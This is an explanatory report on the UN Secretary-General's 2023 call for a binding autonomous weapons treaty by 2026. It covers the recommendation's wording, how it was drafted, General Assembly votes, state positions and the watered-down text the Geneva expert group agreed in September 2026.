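# The UN Secretary-General's 2023 New Agenda for Peace and its call for an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026

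## What the 2023 policy brief recommended and how it was drafted

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief on peace and security. It recommended, among other things, that states conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026 to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the rest. As 2026 ends, there is no such treaty. At a conference in Geneva in November, governments agreed only to start working out rules, and they left open whether those rules will be legally binding.

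An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after someone activates it. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. For example, a drone counts as an autonomous weapon if it patrols an area and attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a tank, but not if a pilot picks each target. Reports that armies already use such weapons are growing, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

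Guterres wrote the brief as one of a series of inputs to the Summit of the Future, the 2024 meeting at which states adopted a declaration called the Pact for the Future. A Secretary-General cannot make law for states, so they were free to accept, rewrite or ignore his recommendations, and some guard that freedom closely. The UN Committee for Programme and Coordination's *Draft report* (2024) records the view that UN plans should avoid even referring to an earlier disarmament agenda of Guterres's, because not all member states had approved it.

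Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its meetings decide by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the "expert group") is open to all parties. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its agenda for 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats could therefore write down what a treaty might contain without agreeing that there would be one. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, supports disarmament talks such as these but has no vote.

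### The text, clause by clause

The passage on autonomous weapons comes under Action 11 of the brief, which deals with new technologies and new domains of conflict. Paragraph 75 gives the reasons for the recommendation, which follows in a single sentence. Guterres first writes that fully autonomous weapons "may strain or even erode existing legal frameworks". He also cites humanitarian, ethical and security concerns and a threat to human rights. He then calls machines that can take lives with no human involved "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" and says international law should prohibit them.

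The recommendation opens with the words "Building on the progress made in multilateral negotiations", which is a generous description of the talks. States had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, but in 2023 they had not begun to negotiate a treaty, and campaigners were still asking them to start.

Guterres then asked states to "conclude, by 2026" a treaty, which means finishing it by then. For outer space, one paragraph earlier, he asked them only to develop norms and then "launch negotiations", with no date. No other recommendation under Action 11 has a deadline. "By 2026" could strictly mean before the year began, but it is fairer to judge whether states had a treaty by the end of 2026.

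A "legally binding instrument" is a treaty or protocol that creates obligations in international law for the states that join it, but not for those that stay out. The term excludes political declarations and codes of conduct.

The instrument should "prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems that function without human control or oversight", with a further condition about international humanitarian law. That law, also called the law of armed conflict, includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. The instrument should also "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". This clause omits the word "lethal", so it would also cover a system that destroys only equipment. Guterres did not say what the regulations should require.

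The recommendation has four elements that can be compared with what states did afterwards: the 2026 deadline, binding legal force, a prohibition of one class of weapons, and regulation of all the others. Diplomats call the combination of prohibition and regulation a two-tier approach, and a 2025 draft resolution of the UN General Assembly uses that term for Guterres's calls. States could adopt some of these elements without the others. For example, they could agree on both tiers in a non-binding document, or start work on a binding treaty without setting a deadline for finishing it.

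### Which weapons the ban would cover

The New Agenda for Peace calls for a ban on systems that no human controls or oversees, "and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. It is unclear from this wording whether a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned or only one.

A warship's automatic missile defence detects an incoming missile by radar and fires without waiting for anyone's approval, because the crew has only seconds. Normally the crew decides when to switch the system on, watches it and can stop it. The system shoots at missiles over open water, so using it lawfully is not hard. With the crew watching, it therefore meets neither condition for a ban. If the crew leaves it running and nobody watches, it works without control or oversight but can still be used lawfully, at least away from airliners and fishing boats. Whether the treaty would ban it then depends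 on whether the "and" means that a weapon must meet both conditions or only one.

| Weapon | If a weapon must meet both conditions | If one condition is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence, crew watching and able to stop it | Regulated | Regulated |
| The same system, running with nobody watching | Regulated | Banned |
| Supervised weapon that can never be used lawfully | Regulated | Banned |
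| Unsupervised weapon that can never be used lawfully | Banned | Banned |

Requiring both conditions is the more natural reading of the grammar, but it would exempt a weapon that could never be used lawfully as long as a person oversaw it (the third row). It might also leave almost nothing to ban. Nearly any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, such as in an empty desert, so if "cannot be used" means "cannot be used in any circumstances", very few weapons qualify, and humanitarian law already forbids their use.

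Austria (2025), one of the governments pressing hardest for a treaty, thinks a ban on these weapons would still be useful. Its diplomats point out that many disarmament treaties spell out how humanitarian law applies to a particular weapon, and that some prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with that law. A treaty can also forbid states to develop or make a weapon, which a rule about use does not do.

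If meeting one condition is enough for a weapon to be banned, the ban is broad, but it may cover defensive systems that few people find repugnant. Its scope also depends heavily on what "oversight" means. A sailor with two seconds to press a gun's stop button is overseeing it in some sense, but it is unclear from the recommendation whether that is enough.

A third possibility is that the second half comments on the first, which the comma before "and which" allows. In Guterres's view, weapons without human control cannot comply with the law, so the two phrases would describe the same weapons. This fits paragraph 75, where the absence of human involvement is by itself the ground for prohibition. It would also explain why the UN's own short versions differ. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief*, Guterres described a ban on systems "that function without human control"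 and mentioned neither humanitarian law nor the regulation of other systems. The United Nations' summary sheet, *Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 9*, describes a ban on systems that do not comply with humanitarian law and regulation of the others, but does not mention human control. If the two phrases describe the same weapons, both versions describe the ban correctly. This is weak evidence, since speeches and summaries leave out details, and the unattended ship's gun suggests that the two classes differ.

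Guterres soon used a test based on how a weapon behaves, rather than on who is in charge of it and whether it can be used lawfully, as in the July wording. On 5 October 2023 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed for a treaty that would, as Human Rights Watch (2023) described it, prohibit autonomous weapons that function in a way that makes their effects unpredictable. The ship's gun would probably pass this test even unattended, because its makers know what it fires at and under what conditions. A weapon that picked targets by a method its operators could not anticipate would fail, however closely they watched it.

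The appeal's central request, as quoted in a later Austrian submission to the UN, was for states to launch negotiations on a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". The July recommendation had set the same date but had not mentioned launching negotiations.

### What the recommendation leaves open

Guterres did not name a forum for negotiating the autonomous weapons treaty. For outer space he had specified "the relevant United Nations disarmament bodies", but for autonomous weapons he referred only to the progress already made. The choice of forum affects how many states it takes to block a treaty, and under the CCW's consensus rule a single state can do so. Elsewhere in the brief, Guterres complained that some disarmament institutions had been deadlocked for more than two decades.

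Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to a less obvious route inside the CCW, under Article 8 of the convention. One or more states send the Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and he asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (65 or more) agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW. This guarantees neither a text nor the participation of the main military powers. States could also begin negotiations through a vote in the General Assembly. The recommendation is compatible with any of these routes.

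The brief also does not define an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 75 refers to "fully autonomous" systems and to machines with "power and discretion", while the recommendation refers to "lethal" systems and then to "all other types". Governments could support the entire brief and still disagree about whether it covered a given missile. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that included a definition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called that text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

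The New Agenda for Peace contains nothing on verification. Guterres proposed an independent body to hold states accountable for cyberattacks, but he suggested no counterpart for autonomous weapons. One would be hard to design, because a ship's gun can be the same equipment whether or not a crew watches it, and an inspector who examined it in port could not tell how the navy operates it in battle.

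Paragraph 76 deals separately with military uses of artificial intelligence, a wider field than autonomous weapons. For example, a program that sifts surveillance data and suggests targets to an officer, who then decides whether to fire, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. Guterres wanted national strategies and a multilateral process to develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI, and he raised the possibility of a new global body to reduce the risks. He also asked for a global framework on the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. He set no deadline for any of this and did not ask for a binding treaty on military AI. Progress on military AI principles therefore does not count as progress on the 2023 recommendation for an autonomous weapons treaty, though the 2025 draft resolution asks states to keep the two discussions complementary.

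### Where the ideas came from

The brief's moral language was several years old. Guterres had been saying since 2018 that machines able to take lives on their own are morally repugnant and that international law should ban them. In his disarmament agenda, published that year by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), he offered to help states find new political or legal arrangements to keep humans in control of the use of force. By 2023 he had dropped the political option and was calling only for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the brief, accurately describing it as strengthening his earlier calls.

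The brief's mandate came from *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 report on the future of the UN. The report proposed a new agenda for peace and listed autonomous weapons among the strategic risks to reduce. The General Assembly responded in November 2021 with a resolution asking him to consult widely on his proposals.

Governments and campaigners then told the Secretariat what they wanted. In October 2022 Austria delivered a statement on behalf of seventy states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, calling for urgent attention to the risks of autonomy in weapons. Two months later, Austria's contribution to the brief, *A New Agenda for Peace* (2022), called for an international framework "including legally binding provisions" to keep humans accountable for the use of force, but proposed no date.

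The campaigners' paper is closer to the final text. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs* called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument with "both prohibitions and regulations". The coalition counted ninety states in favour and cited a February 2023 communiqué in which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for negotiations. The submission includes binding force, a prohibition and regulation, which are three of the four elements. It does not include the date, although the coalition wanted talks to begin urgently. The overlap does not prove that the drafters took the idea from the campaign, because many governments had already made written proposals that combined prohibitions and regulations, as the coalition noted.

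### Who held the pen

An annex to the brief describes the consultations. Thirty-three states, three groups of states, and ten regional and other organisations sent written contributions. Officials met ambassadors from each of the UN's five regional groups and held three expert-level consultations, including one on strategic risks. An open call to civil society brought in nearly a hundred submissions. Inside the UN, more than 200 people took part in over a dozen thematic meetings on topics including disarmament and new technologies.

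Not all contributors supported a treaty. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' consultation page, *A New Agenda for Peace*, lists China, India, Russia and the United Kingdom as well as Austria and Mexico. It does not list the United States, which may still have contributed, since contributors could opt out of publication. The page also lists civil society groups, including Stop Killer Robots and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Reaching Critical Will, the League's disarmament programme, describes its contribution in *Our contribution to the New Agenda for Peace*, which covered autonomous weapons among other subjects.

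The annex refers to "co-lead departments" without naming them. Their names appear in IDPS (2023), a notice from the International Dialogue on Peacebuilding and Statebuilding, a forum on fragile and conflict-affected countries that met the drafters online in March 2023. The notice lists four "penholders", the UN's word for those responsible for a draft: the departments for political affairs and for peacekeeping, the office for counter-terrorism, and UNODA.

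The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) also gathered its own material, issuing its *Call for civil society inputs on ideas and priorities for disarmament* (2022) on 14 December 2022 with a deadline of 15 January 2023. Stop Killer Robots addressed its submission to UNODA but must have finished it after the deadline, because the submission cites a Central American communiqué of 27 March 2023.

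The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was one of four penholders and collected ideas on this subject, so its staff very likely had a hand in paragraph 75. But the record does not show whether they wrote it, who added the clause about humanitarian law, or who chose the year. In her foreword to UNODA's *2023 United Nations Disarmament Yearbook*, Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of the office, presents the brief as the Secretary-General's own and claims no part in it for her staff. The file code in the United Nations library's record begins with EOSG, the initials of the Executive Office of the Secretary-General. This is consistent with several departments drafting the brief and Guterres's own office issuing it, and any sentence may have changed at the last stage. The evidence supports attributing the recommendation to Guterres, but not to UNODA.

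In September 2023, Jenna Russo of the International Peace Institute, a think tank, interviewed Asif Khan, a director in the UN's political affairs department and one of the brief's lead drafters. The interview is the fullest public account from a drafter. Khan said the team wanted a brief that states "of different ideological persuasions" would find credible. He expected some of its recommendations, including those on disarmament and new technology, to move forward in other negotiations besides the Pact for the Future. He did not discuss autonomous weapons specifically.

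### Why 2026

Neither paragraph 75, the recommendation, nor Khan gave a reason for choosing 2026. When Guterres repeated the deadline in a 2024 report, he wrote of a "strong sense that time is running out", according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. That is a reason to hurry, but not a reason to choose 2026 over 2025 or 2027. The date may have come from the Secretariat or from one of the other thirty-odd governments that wrote in.

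Two events scheduled for 2026 may explain the brief's deadline. The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the sixth met in December 2021 (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022), so anyone drafting in 2023 could expect the seventh in 2026. Guterres's second term as Secretary-General also ends on 31 December 2026. By April of that year, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt was calling it decisive for autonomous weapons, and the first reason he gave was the decisions due that year (Kmentt, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, 2026). But he was speaking nearly three years after the brief, and Guterres's deadline had itself helped to make the year important. The review conference seems the likelier explanation, because a new CCW protocol needs a conference to adopt it and this was the largest one scheduled, although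 the recommendation never mentions the CCW.

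## How states responded at the Summit of the Future and in the General Assembly

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, fourteen months after Guterres published his brief. On autonomous weapons, they agreed to "advance with urgency discussions", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024). Like Guterres, they called for urgency, but only in talks that were already under way in Geneva. They adopted none of the four elements of his 2023 recommendation: they set no date, did not say that an instrument should be legally binding, and called for neither a ban on some systems nor regulation of the rest.

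A stronger draft from August 2024 recommended acting "with urgency" to develop an instrument to address the risks of autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The final text does not identify the risks. Stop Killer Robots blames the weaker wording on push-back from Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States over five revisions. This is a campaigner's account and does not show which government removed which words, but it fits what Russia and the United States said elsewhere. Russia opposes any binding instrument, and the United States told the First Committee in 2023 that it was too early to negotiate one.

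The leaders adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia and six other states tried to amend it from the floor, but their amendment concerned UN interference in countries' domestic affairs, not weapons. Adopting a text without a vote gives the most reluctant governments a lot of influence over its wording. In the General Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of the rest. Supporters of a treaty therefore had more freedom there to seek stronger wording, but they made little use of it.

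### Four resolutions

The First Committee votes on a draft resolution, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later. The same countries can vote both times, though not all of them attend. Resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations to states, but the Assembly can use them to assign tasks to the Secretary-General.

Austria led the effort for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. On 1 November 2023 the First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The full Assembly adopted the text on 22 December as resolution 78/241. The resolution asked Guterres to gather views on autonomous weapons and report back, and it put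 the subject on the next session's agenda. It did not endorse a binding treaty or the 2026 date. No state voted against the paragraph requesting the report. Russia abstained on that paragraph, and South Africa did so partly because of the cost.

The committee approved a follow-up resolution on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62, and Russia again voted against. States decided to hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 and invited the Geneva expert group to take Guterres's report into account. They again left out his proposed treaty and its 2026 deadline.

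The 2025 resolution came closest to the recommendation. The UN General Assembly draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), sponsored by Austria and others, noted Guterres's calls to start negotiating a binding instrument, but did not endorse them. It also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which resembles part of Guterres's ban but only restates existing law. Its main request was that the CCW's parties work towards completing the expert group's elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". It set no 2026 deadline and did not say whether the negotiations should produce binding law.

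Russia still objected to those last words. Its delegate argued in the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) that they prejudged the outcome in Geneva and rewrote the expert group's mandate, and urged other states to vote against the draft. The committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's library record.

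In autumn 2026 the First Committee backed another resolution with 163 votes in favour, the figure in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly votes separately, and in the three previous years it did so between 1 and 22 December.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
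|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | | 163 for | Not reported |

Vote totals are a poor guide to trends in support. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of votes in favour rose from 152 to 166 in the plenary but fell from 164 to 161 in the committee. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the plenary rise as good news. Attendance probably explains much of the movement. In 2025, for example, eight more states took part in the plenary vote than in the committee vote, and eight more voted in favour.

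The resolutions' modesty seems to have been deliberate. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed officials from all the UN's regional groups in confidence for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study. According to the interviewees, states that want a treaty were trying to keep the support of a small, mostly Western group that accepts only the CCW as a forum. They could meanwhile use New York to discuss subjects that get little time in Geneva, such as human rights and the spread of these weapons. On this account, the resolutions won large majorities partly because they left the treaty out.

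### The Secretary-General's 2024 report

Guterres's report (A/79/88) came out on 6 August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions representing more than 73 countries, since some states wrote jointly, and on another 33 from the International Committee of the Red Cross and civil society groups. According to its summary, reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model UN conference, the report summarises states' views on definitions, risks, possible benefits and next steps, "without prejudice to their individual positions".

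Guterres found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential for accountability and for compliance with international law. A Stop Killer Robots research project counted 47 of the 58 submissions as supporting some form of prohibition or regulation, which could include non-binding rules. Governments chose whether to submit, so those that did may have cared more about the subject than the rest. According to Arms Control Today, Stop Killer Robots also listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided.

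States disagreed most clearly over where to hold talks. Some wanted to stay entirely within the CCW, while others wanted to pursue a binding treaty elsewhere, for instance in the General Assembly. Guterres encouraged both the CCW's expert group and the Assembly to continue their work, calling the Assembly "a venue for inclusive discussions" because nearly every country belongs to it.

In his 2024 conclusions, the Secretary-General repeated all four elements, including the date, and changed the ban only by removing a comma. In 2023 the comma had separated the words about human control from the condition about humanitarian law. Removing it makes the condition look more like an extra requirement and less like a comment on the words before it, so the 2024 wording slightly favours the narrow reading of the ban. But he also wrote that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines is a moral line",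 an objection that does not depend on whether a particular weapon can be used lawfully.

### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations that states had ordered in resolution 79/62 opened on 12 May 2025. Adedeji Ebo, UNODA's deputy head, said in his welcoming remarks that they were meant to tell New York delegates what the expert group in Geneva was doing and to discuss matters in Guterres's report that the group had not covered in detail. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and a briefing by the group's chair.

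In a message to the meeting, Guterres said that "time is running out to take preventative action" and that every voice must be heard, according to the United Nations. Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025) reported that he still wanted prohibitions and regulations by 2026. When the meeting took place, states had at most nineteen months left and had not begun to negotiate.

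Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the consultations, about half the UN's members. Russia's delegate said that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia had reason to dismiss the consultations because it opposes moving the subject to New York. However, supporters did not get a second round. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly thanked the participants and encouraged "further exchanges" but did not organise any.

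### The arguments for and against a treaty

Russia's delegate told the UN General Assembly's committee in 2023 that existing humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no updating. Türkiye agreed, pointing out that the law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Egypt wants fully autonomous weapons banned. Its delegate said that even if an algorithm could work out what is legal, it could "never determine what is ethical". Russia rejects this argument as a basis for law, and in 2025 it opposed imposing subjective requirements such as ethical ones.

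Egypt and Russia would probably still disagree even if the technology worked perfectly. If machines followed the law better than soldiers do, much of the legal case for a ban would disappear, but Egypt's objection would remain.

Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can do some tasks better than human operators and with fewer mistakes. South Korea, which voted for the 2023 resolution, wanted benefits and risks kept in balance. Supporters of a treaty concede part of this, recognising in the 2025 resolution that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". But Guterres proposed to regulate most autonomous weapons rather than ban them, so the possible benefits are a reason to keep the ban narrow, not to reject a treaty.

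Other governments thought a treaty was premature. The United States and Australia said in 2023 that the time was not right, and that states should first clarify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. They had submitted draft articles in Geneva to do this, together with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China wanted agreement on a definition first. Türkiye feared that a binding text without a definition would be open to abuse, and preferred to start with a code of conduct. South Korea said that an "arbitrary deadline would not be helpful", without mentioning the 2026 deadline Guterres had proposed three months earlier.

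Some of the officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed worried that early rules would miss the most common uses of autonomous weapons, which nobody can yet predict with confidence. Others thought governments would act only after a disaster. They cited Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, which helped bring about a treaty on cluster munitions two years later. They may be right, but that is hardly a reason to wait, since the autonomous weapons treaty is meant to prevent such a disaster.

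Supporters reply that the technology moves faster than diplomacy. Egypt also questioned the motives for the delay, saying that some states resist rules because they believe they can keep "absolute dominance" in the field. In Geneva in August 2024, Brazil warned that the consensus procedure should not become an excuse for "delays or procrastinations", according to Arms Control Today.

A state's position on a treaty does not determine which forum it prefers. Pakistan and Argentina want binding rules, but as a new protocol to the CCW. Russia and the United States also prefer the CCW. Russia says the key military states take part in it, and the United States values its mix of diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise. Both have warned against a parallel process in New York. Indonesia valued the General Assembly because countries outside the CCW can take part. Human Rights Watch argues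 that the Assembly could also consider questions the Geneva talks have neglected, including human rights and regional stability.

Any single party can block a treaty in the CCW. A majority in the General Assembly can start negotiations, but it cannot make the states that build autonomous weapons join the resulting agreement. Many officials in the SIPRI study thought an agreement would have little effect without the support of these states, sometimes naming China, India, Russia and the United States. Some others warned against giving a few military powers so much influence over the law of war, especially since they thought those powers complied with it poorly.

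Some officials wanted a group of like-minded states to start work on an autonomous weapons treaty, as happened with the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Others regretted the haste behind the 2017 treaty and pointed out that many states feel it does not serve their interests. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine had cited their security when they announced that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. These countries are near Russia and are giving up limits they had already accepted, so it will be hard to persuade them to accept new ones that Russia rejects.

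### What a vote shows

A government's yes vote or abstention on the 2023 resolution does not show its position on a treaty. The United States and Australia both voted for the resolution and, in the same meeting, opposed negotiating a treaty. China abstained, although it supports an eventual binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. It objected, among other things, that the text blurred the distinction between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and the wider class of autonomous weapons.

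A vote in favour shows that a government is willing to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda and to accept the particular task in the text, such as requesting a report or, two rounds of votes later, calling for the work in Geneva to be finished. Even this support can be conditional. In 2025 the United Kingdom spoke for fifteen states, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. According to the United Nations, they welcomed the draft's support for the expert group but insisted that any negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", which left them uncommitted to a binding treaty.

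A better test is whether states say they are ready to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of its chair's working draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. Two months later, 156 voted for the resolution in committee. More than 42 states probably want a treaty, because signing the statement also meant accepting that draft as a starting point. But the gap between 42 and 156 is large, and even a state that is ready to negotiate may decline to join the resulting treaty.

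Blanchard and Goussac conclude that the public debate wrongly makes states' positions look like a choice for or against negotiating a binding treaty. They describe officials weighing eight factors, including timing, the likely effect on other states' behaviour, the legitimacy of the forum and domestic pressures. Foreign ministries, for example, tend to give more weight to humanitarian concerns than defence ministries do. Short public statements reveal little of this. Outsiders cannot check the confidential interviews, but states' explanations of vote support the finding. Russia rules out a treaty, Türkiye wants a code of conduct first, China wants a definition first, the United States said in 2023 that it was too soon, and Pakistan supports negotiations, but in Geneva. An offer that might persuade one of these governments could fail to persuade the others.

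According to the study, there may be more room for agreement than the public debate suggests, though such varied positions could make it harder to settle on one way forward. The study found that most states accept the CCW as a suitable forum, and it attributes the lack of progress to a shortage of political will and leadership. This seems too optimistic about the prospects for a binding instrument, because agreement on a forum does not help much if one of its members opposes any such instrument and can block it there.

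The officials did agree on timing. They thought it would be wrong to start a new process, or settle the future direction of the talks, before the expert group's mandate expired at the end of 2026. Guterres wanted a finished treaty by then, so even governments that shared his aim were putting off a decision on next steps until his deadline.

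## The text agreed by the Geneva expert group in September 2026

The expert group received its first three-year mandate in November 2023, four months after Guterres's brief. The CCW's parties asked the group to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument and left the instrument's legal nature open, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group had to report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026. The parties hoped it would finish a year earlier, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Delegates met for ten days a year.

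The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty for governments to sign and ratify. In the last week, Portugal's delegate reminded the others that "we are not codifying or developing new international law", according to the UN's automatic transcript, and argued that this allowed more flexibility. Governments still disputed single words, perhaps because wording they accepted now would be hard to keep out of a later treaty.

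They also disagreed about what the mandate should lead to. Norway's delegate said the parties had asked for elements of an instrument, so the next step was to negotiate one, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the group finished. Türkiye told the group that its work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis for one.

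### How the draft changed

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group for all three years. At its second session of 2024, he proposed a "rolling text", a single draft that combined states' proposals, and he revised it as they commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. The last two, issued on consecutive days, covered only the description of an autonomous weapon. A month later, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) thought the group might not reach consensus because states still disagreed about that description and about how to ensure human control.

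GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, was fairly ambitious. It prohibited using autonomous weapons that could never comply with humanitarian law, or any whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as that law requires. States were not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. For other autonomous weapons, states were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

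The last session opened on 31 August 2026. That Thursday, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. He explained that some states rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He therefore left the subject to possible future negotiations. The omission was a significant loss, because a ban on making such weapons would have gone beyond the existing rule against using them.

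Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut but accepted it. Switzerland called what remained a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". More deletions followed within two days, and both countries accepted them. On Friday the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats work past a deadline as if the day had not ended. This is probably why the chair dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended early on the 5th.

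### Which weapons the text covers

The agreed description covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Shortly before its adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record that, as he understood it, a system's purpose and primary function make no difference, and that the group had considered proposals based on them but not adopted them. A warship's automatic missile defence would therefore count as an autonomous weapon whether or not the crew was watching it.

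States argued longest about weapons whose targets a person has partly chosen. On the chair's reading, a system falls outside the description of an autonomous weapon if the people behind the attack have picked a specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. It falls inside if they give it only a category of target and it finds the members itself. A drone sent to attack any tank it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon, but a missile fired at a tank column that an officer has identified is not, apparently even if the missile selects which tank to hit.

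An army could try to avoid the rules by calling every tank in a sector one formation. The chair's explanation makes this harder, and Colombia and Ireland both referred to it afterwards as accompanying the text. But the explanation is the chair's own interpretation, and the description itself does not prejudge future understandings.

### What states must do about them

Delegates disagreed about what the text prohibits. France's delegate found "clear prohibitions" in it, while Cuba's regretted the removal of prohibitions on use. Both were partly right. The text still restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch, but states dropped the separate prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the report restates general rules when developers and armies need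 specific guidance.

The 2026 text added little on prohibitions to what the group had agreed in 2023. The group had already concluded then that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

States also agreed that "control and human judgment" are needed to use these weapons lawfully. The 2025 drafts had the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "human" can apply to both nouns. In the new order it arguably applies only to judgment, so control could consist partly of technical limits built into the weapon. The United Kingdom preferred the new order, arguing that people exercise judgment while states apply control measures to their systems. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*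 (2026), had urged states to attach "human" to both words. The African states wanted judgment to come first and inform control.

States agreed on the phrase but disagree about what it requires. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control. Russia thinks each state should choose its own forms of control. The wording is still useful to treaty supporters, because a government that accepted it can no longer easily argue that a machine could comply with the law without any human judgment.

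In the final days, states weakened the practical measures most. They dropped a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. They also dropped legal reviews after a weapon has been modified, ethical considerations, and references to design and development. Norway's delegate said the text includes only some of the measures needed to keep humans in control. The text also contains steps to reduce bias and other risks.

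The agreed text also leaves out an earlier requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Brazil's delegate said that all earlier versions had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December 2025 text does not contain these words. According to Ireland, the chair's draft of June 2026 did. Armenia was still praising the safeguards on reliability on the Thursday of the last session, so they were probably removed in the last day and a half.

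Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. In den Bosch's own summary was slightly broader, describing control and human judgment as necessary for compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That could include human rights law, though governments disagree about how far it applies in war.

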